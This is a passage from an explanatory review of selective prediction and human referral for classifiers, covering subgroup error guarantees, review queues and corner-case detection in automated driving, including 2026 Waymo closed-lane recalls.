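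If a guarantee limits the error rate on accepted predictions to *U*, and a subclass makes up a share *q* of those predictions, the subclass's error rate can be as high as *U*/*q*. With *U* at 2% and *q* at 3%, that is 67%. With *U* at 5%, the system could misclassify every accepted member of the subclass and still meet the guarantee.

If a system makes no errors on the test images it accepts, it makes none on the accepted images of any subclass. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, averaged two networks' predictions on 917 images of cervical cells and found no errors among the most confident 72.8%. This cutoff depends on the test labels, so the error rate may be higher on new images. The rarest of the seven cell types had only 70 images. If the system accepted 51 of them without an error, the true error rate for that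 type could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

### Thresholds for each group

Developers can protect a subclass by setting a separate threshold for it and certifying the error rate within it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. The paper's method arranges the questions in a tree, from the full set down to narrow groups such as difficult questions on one topic. It certifies a threshold for each group, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. A question that the narrowest group's threshold rejects can still pass a broader group's threshold.

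On one test, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder test, one of those two refused every question and the other exceeded the limit in its worst group.

The method drops any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples, so a rare subclass may be covered only by the broader group's guarantee. Even 30 examples are often too few, since certifying an error rate below 5% takes at least 59 accepted examples without an error. If the subclass makes up 3% of accepted predictions, collecting 59 examples takes about 2,000 accepted images in total. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the minimum rises to 117 examples, or about 3,900 images. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 examples is only 30%, so most developers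 would need more.

Calibration examples provide less evidence when their errors are related. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tested a language model that extracted 13,859 values from 800 receipts. Errors on the same receipt tended to occur together, which roughly halved the effective number of calibration examples. With separate thresholds for three groups of values, the system could certify a 10% error limit while accepting 17.1% of the values if it treated them as independent, but only 6.0% if it treated whole receipts as the independent units. Using several X-rays of one patient could also reduce the effective number of examples.

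Group thresholds did better than a single threshold on these receipts, where only 49% of the values were correct, but worse on document collections where the model was more accurate. The advantage also disappeared when Gurram used other language models on the same receipts.

A separate threshold can't make up for a score that ranks the subclass's errors badly. In the normal-distribution example, if the system accepted only one in 10,000 predictions for the group with 60% accuracy, about 11% of the accepted predictions would still be wrong.

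The system also has to know which group a new image belongs to, and hospitals may record a patient's sex, but nobody records a cat's fur colour. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), Zhang, Masroor and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate predictor for each patient group, plus a network that uses only the image to set how much weight each predictor and a clinician receive. They report a better balance of accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload than methods that address fairness or human review separately. The training data still need group labels.

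### Who waits for review

Even when every group has the same threshold, some groups can be sent to review much more often than others. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests with species captions, one model accepted 82% of all bird pictures but only 60% of those in the least accepted group.

Rare classes show the same pattern. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained a network on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. A threshold on softmax confidence, meant to refer 10% of all X-rays, referred 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The differences between groups can also be small. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict students' answers abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for every recorded gender. They abstained more for older students,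 probably because those students had harder questions.

Referring a group for review more often is reasonable if the classifier makes more errors on it, but whether this helps depends on how long the review takes. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) chose a referral threshold using one group of patients and applied it to 811 others. The system referred 17% of the patients with cancer and 6% of those without. A quick review could lead to an earlier cancer diagnosis, but a long queue would delay diagnosis for the patients who most need it. The system also classified 46 cancers (17% of all the cancers) as benign without referring them, so nobody would have reviewed them.

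Developers can reduce unequal referral by changing the score, but this can raise error rates. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the confidence score with the highest raw class score. On Waterbirds, this shrank the differences in acceptance between groups but raised the overall error rate among accepted predictions by about 2 points. On another dataset, it raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points. For one model on that dataset, it was no better than adding random noise to the original score, which also makes referral more equal because acceptance then depends less on anything in the picture.

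### What reviewers receive and what they correct

Reviewers have limited time, so it matters how many of the flagged cases are real errors. *SpatialUQ* (2026) scored chest X-ray predictions by their spatial consistency. The table compares one SpatialUQ threshold with the York run-time test and the 80 least confident predictions in the ultrasound study.

| Test | Cases referred | Referrals that were real errors | Share of all errors referred |
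|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paterson and colleagues, cats and dogs | 3.6% | 17% | About 6% |
| *SpatialUQ*, chest X-rays | 4.3% | 59% | About 10% |
| Nazarov and colleagues, breast ultrasound | 10% | 34% | 29% |

These figures partly reflect how often each classifier is wrong, so they can't be used to rank the methods. About a quarter of the chest X-ray predictions were failures, for example, so even random referral would have had a success rate of about 25%. In all three tests, most errors never reached a reviewer. The same was true in *RetinaGuard* (2026), a study of retinal screening, where referring the least confident 10% of cases caught 33 of 229 unsafe decisions, compared with about 23 expected by chance. A learned combination of uncertainty measures caught 48.

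Referring patients to a doctor reduces the number of errors only if the doctor makes fewer mistakes on them than the classifier. In the ultrasound study, the classifier was wrong on 27 of the 80 referred patients. Nazarov and colleagues didn't test how well doctors would do on these cases, which may be harder than average for people too.

Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to each classify 150 galaxy pictures that a system had referred. Some participants received an even mix of two classes, and others received mostly one class. The second group was less accurate on the class that made up most of their queue, whichever class it was. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a more even mix and start to doubt their judgement after seeing the same answer many times.

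This could undermine referral for rare inputs. If the system mostly refers members of a rare class, they become common in the review queue, and reviewers may make more mistakes on them. But the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the task required no expertise, so radiologists might behave differently. Earlier studies found another risk in mammography and airport screening, where people more often missed targets that appeared in about 10% of images or fewer.

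### Could familiarity catch the confident errors?

A confidence threshold can't catch an error on a rare input if the network is confident in its prediction. A familiarity score, such as the commonality score or a distance to the training examples, might catch it if the input activates the network in an unusual way for its predicted class. But like any signal added to confidence, the score helps only if it separates right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose it flags half of the 300 accepted predictions from the rare subclass in the earlier example, but flags right and wrong predictions at the same rate. Reviewers would receive 45 errors and 105 correct predictions. The other 150 predictions would also include 45 errors, so the error rate on accepted members of the subclass would remain 30%.

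Flagging unfamiliar inputs can also make referral less equal across groups. *FairOD* (2020) warns that outlier detectors flag members of small social groups too often because the groups are small.

No published study appears to have tested whether a familiarity score catches confident errors on a labelled rare subclass. Shin and Kim found that using a distance with confidence could work slightly better than confidence alone, but they measured errors overall. The distance Gogulapati tested had a rank correlation of only about 0.39 with confidence, so it contained different information, but he suggests that much of the difference may be noise. He did not test stronger measures, such as nearest-neighbour distance.

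Two related studies measured instability instead of familiarity. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used an instability score to flag 70% of the Waterbirds training images from the two smallest groups. Those groups made up 5% of the training set but 37% of the flagged images, so the score found rare examples. However, the test used training images and did not measure errors at run time.

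Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, rotated chest X-rays and measured how much the features a pretrained network extracted from them changed. One classifier detected 54% of collapsed lungs in the least stable quarter of the X-rays, compared with 78% in the second most stable quarter. Shu and colleagues call these failures overconfident, but their averages don't establish that the classifier was confident about the cases it missed. Average confidence was highest in the least stable quarter because of X-rays without a collapsed lung. On X-rays with a collapsed lung, the classifier was slightly less confident in that quarter than in the others.

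## What is a corner case in automated driving, and can it be recognised?

Corner cases in automated driving are rare or unexpected situations that a system handles badly. Engineers try to recognise them beforehand, or at least as they arise, because a driverless car on a freeway has to act within seconds and can't wait for a person to review a doubtful case, as a hospital can with an X-ray. Researchers disagree about whether surprise, danger or missing training data makes something a corner case, and the definition determines what a detector should look for.

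### Unpredictable objects and levels of difficulty

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system can't predict. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft entering the camera image may be unpredictable, but it rarely matters for driving, and an erratic pedestrian doesn't matter if they are far from the car's path. An unusual event that the system can predict isn't a corner case either, because Bolte and colleagues assume the system will respond to it sensibly.

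The proposed detector follows the definition. One network predicts the next video frame from the previous ones, and a large difference between the predicted and the real frame means something unexpected happened. Another network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, which gives the type and location of each object. A final step combines this information into a score between 0 and 1. A car could use the score as a warning, and developers could use it to pick unusual scenes out of recorded video and repeat them in training. However, only eight of the 19 classes count as relevant, and all eight are people or vehicles, so a fallen tree or a row of traffic cones would not qualify as a corner case even if it was unexpected.

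*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) keeps this definition but sorts corner cases into five levels. In theory, detection gets harder from the first row of the table to the last.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is faulty | Dead pixels in the camera |
| Domain | The general conditions or the place | Heavy snow |
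| Object | A kind of object | A bear on a residential street |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | A fallen tree on the road |
| Scenario | Events over a series of images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

They wrote their examples almost as instructions, so that research teams can stage and record such situations instead of waiting for them to happen.

However, the levels depend on what people consider unusual. The scene level includes a rush-hour traffic jam, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that some automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. The listed cases are also not all dangerous or all new. The scenario level includes overtaking a cyclist, which is risky but familiar, and joining a freeway for the first time, which is new but harmless.

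### Edge cases and corner cases

*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) describes a distinction between edge cases and corner cases proposed by Vater and colleagues. In an edge case, a single condition is extreme, such as exceptionally poor visibility. In a corner case, several conditions that are normal on their own combine into a rare situation, such as moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic when the car ahead brakes suddenly. By this rule, dead pixels and heavy snow would be edge cases, although the list above includes both as corner cases. The survey covers both kinds because the literature rarely separates them.

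They also found no agreed threshold for how rare an edge case must be. Koopman and colleagues instead define an edge case by whether it will occur often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. Suppose a situation arises once per million miles. Someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would encounter it about once in 80 years, but a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would encounter it 200 times a year. The fleet's operator therefore has to design for a situation that an individual driver can reasonably ignore.

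Rahmani and colleagues add that a new situation can be an edge case even if it is not rare, as with electric scooters when they first appeared on the roads. No search of older recordings would have found them. For such situations, the researchers recommend "knowledge-driven" methods, in which experts use their understanding of traffic to anticipate cases missing from the data.

### A definition based on the training data

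Schmidt and colleagues drop the list of examples and define a corner case by how well the training data cover it. If *x* is a new sensor reading, such as a camera image, and *y* is its correct label, it is a corner case when

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

where *P* is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case, the image as a whole looks familiar, but part of it shows something whose label has almost no probability in the training data, such as an aeroplane on the road. In a covariate corner case, the labels are familiar but the whole image looks different, for example because of fog or unusual light.

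Developers can therefore remove a corner case by collecting data. Fog, for example, is no longer a corner case once the training set covers it. Danger also doesn't determine whether a situation is a corner case. Overtaking a cyclist is risky, but it isn't a corner case if the training data contain many such manoeuvres. Schmidt and colleagues leave "observability corner cases" to future work. In these, the danger depends on information that the current image doesn't contain. For example, a driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might run out, even when no child is visible.

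The definition also requires someone to decide which images count as similar and how few similar images are too few. Without a measure of similarity, almost every new photograph would have zero density, because no training image matches it pixel for pixel. One version of the paper's detector uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. Adding a single picture of a new situation would hardly change that distance, so by this measure a situation can still be a corner case when the training set contains an example of it.

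Rare subclasses fit the data-based definition badly. The 377 triangular fours in MNIST make up about 0.6% of its 60,000 training images, a low density but not close to zero. In the York experiment with odd and even digits, errors on nines rose fivefold even though about 1,200 nines remained in the training data. Neither subclass is clearly a corner case under this definition, so a developer who stops collecting data once a situation has some coverage could stop too early.

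A rare subclass may also fit neither type. One of Breitenstein and colleagues' object-level examples is a person on crutches crossing at a traffic light. Schmidt and colleagues say that semantic cases include unfamiliar variants of known categories, but their formula requires the label itself to be almost absent, and "person" is common in driving data. The formula would cover this example only if the training labels distinguished people with crutches from other people, and a hidden subclass has no such label. The example isn't a covariate case either, because the rest of the street looks ordinary.

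### A detector with two branches

The detector has a separate branch for each type. The semantic branch uses a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. For each pixel, the network outputs a positive number κ for each of the *K* known classes, and the number is larger when there is more evidence for that class. The uncertainty of the pixel is

*u* = *K* / (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_*K*).

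With 19 classes, the uncertainty is 0.1 if the numbers add up to 190 and 1 if they add up to 19. The branch then groups uncertain pixels into possible unknown objects. Schmidt and colleagues tried two existing networks of this kind, U3HS and Prior2Former. They present example images of a frisbee and a bear to show that the branch recognises new objects, and refer to the earlier papers on these networks for measurements.

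The covariate branch scores the image as a whole. It averages the network's internal features over all positions in the image to get one list of numbers, then measures how densely the training images' lists surround it. One version uses the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour, and the other fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The researchers also averaged the uncertainty of all the pixels as a simpler baseline.

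They trained the networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather, and tested whether the covariate branch could separate these scenes from those in five other collections. The table gives the AUC.

| Unfamiliar images | Gaussian mixture | 50th neighbour | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Indian roads | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.095 | 0.702 |
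| A2D2, another driving collection | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.370 | 0.185 |
| ACDC: fog, rain, snow and night | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.446 | 0.497 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.502 | 0.660 |

Both density measures worked far better than average uncertainty. U3HS was usually less uncertain on Indian roads than on the familiar German ones, so a warning based on its average uncertainty would have gone off mostly on the German roads. Schmidt and colleagues explain that these networks estimate uncertainty to find small unknown objects, and that averaging over an image hides the patterns produced by a change of weather or place.

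The near-perfect scores call for some caution because the first three collections differ from Cityscapes in camera and location as well as in content, and a detector can get a high AUC by recognising the camera. The detector did worst on Cityscapes images with added fog, where the camera and streets are unchanged.

A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms when corner cases are rare. On the A2D2 images, the Gaussian mixture wrongly flagged about 0.6% of familiar images at the threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a car checks one image per second, and one image in 100,000 shows a corner case. In a million images, or about 278 hours of driving, the detector would catch nine or ten corner-case images and raise about 6,000 false alarms, or about 22 per hour. Rahmani and colleagues note that false alarms cause unnecessary interventions, which disturb passengers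 and traffic.

Like other out-of-distribution detection methods, the covariate branch flags unfamiliar images rather than wrong predictions. It is also unlikely to detect a rare subclass. If a person on crutches takes up 1% of the image, the features at those positions get only about 1% of the weight in the average. The semantic branch could detect the person if the network had little evidence for any known class, but the experiments didn't test this.

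### Obstacles in the fog

Schmidt and colleagues argue that failing to detect light fog may not matter, because light fog does little harm to the network's performance. They tested three fog densities, with visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. As the fog thickened, the AUC for detecting it rose from 0.68 to 0.87 and then 0.985, while Prior2Former's segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas, fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. The detector therefore worked best in the fog where segmentation was worst. However, the comparison has no clear-weather score, so we can't tell how much harm the lightest fog did.

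Another experiment does include clear weather. The researchers added fog to Lost & Found, a collection of images with small obstacles on the road, to create cases that are both semantic and covariate. The table shows the share of ordinary pixels that each network wrongly flagged at the threshold that caught 95% of obstacle pixels, and the AUC for detecting the fog.

| Visibility | False alarms, U3HS | False alarms, Prior2Former | AUC for fog |
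|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 26.1% | 16.8% | – |
| About 600 m | 45.4% | 16.0% | 0.605 |
| About 300 m | 43.8% | 15.3% | 0.703 |
| About 150 m | 40.8% | 17.6% | 0.882 |

The lightest fog harmed U3HS the most by this measure, and the fog detector recognised it only slightly better than chance. This contradicts the argument that fog which is hard to detect is harmless. Prior2Former barely changed, and its average precision, which summarises how well it ranks obstacle pixels above ordinary ones, rose from 66.6% to 69.6% in the densest fog. The harm a corner case does therefore depends on the network as well as the training data.

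The researchers also simulated camera faults with white boxes and random noise, and the detector recognised these faults more reliably as they became more severe. They left out the smallest boxes because the detector couldn't recognise them reliably, and the remaining boxes covered between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image.

All these tests used recorded or altered images. Cheng's test of an activation monitor on a laboratory race track was closer to real driving, but the track had only a few kinds of unusual scene.

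### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Driverless cars encounter such situations in traffic. In April 2026, vehicles run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo reported these events to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

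According to the recall report, the driving system may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the second is a perception problem. A car that correctly recognised the cones could still have driven between them to avoid something else, and a detector of unfamiliar images might not have prevented that.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and began installing new software on June 16. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made cars slow down when the system detected that they might be in one. This is a sensible use of an uncertain signal, because slowing down unnecessarily is usually much less dangerous than driving through a work site at speed. Waymo also improved its procedures for planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Freeway trips began to resume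 on June 25.

On November 5, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off California freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department said the vehicles had entered the zone despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The department also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they were forming a blockade. Waymo said neither incident caused a collision or injury, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

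Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports a new recall of 4,488 vehicles on November 19. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. It is unclear whether those three are the Burlingame entries under a different date. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo updated its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes on November 6, three days before the last incidents listed. He also quotes an official description of the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That wording doesn't establish whether a classifier mislabelled the cones or signs or the fault lay elsewhere in the system.

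Whether these closures were corner cases depends on the definition. Breitenstein and colleagues list a large construction site among their scene-level examples, but cones are not among Bolte and colleagues' relevant classes. Nobody outside Waymo can apply the data-based definition, because it requires access to the training data. Koopman's definition of an edge case fits well, since closures were common enough across the fleet to cause repeated incidents within weeks.

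Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes another November recall, involving a Waymo car that had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection. Something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. This resembles an observability corner case, because a detector that judges each image separately can't take account of an instruction that was given moments earlier and is no longer visible. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on November 6, but on November 20 it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

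Before its cars return to California freeways, Waymo must provide enough evidence that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters in which no car entered the closure. Several cars passing the same work site on the same night would not be independent encounters.
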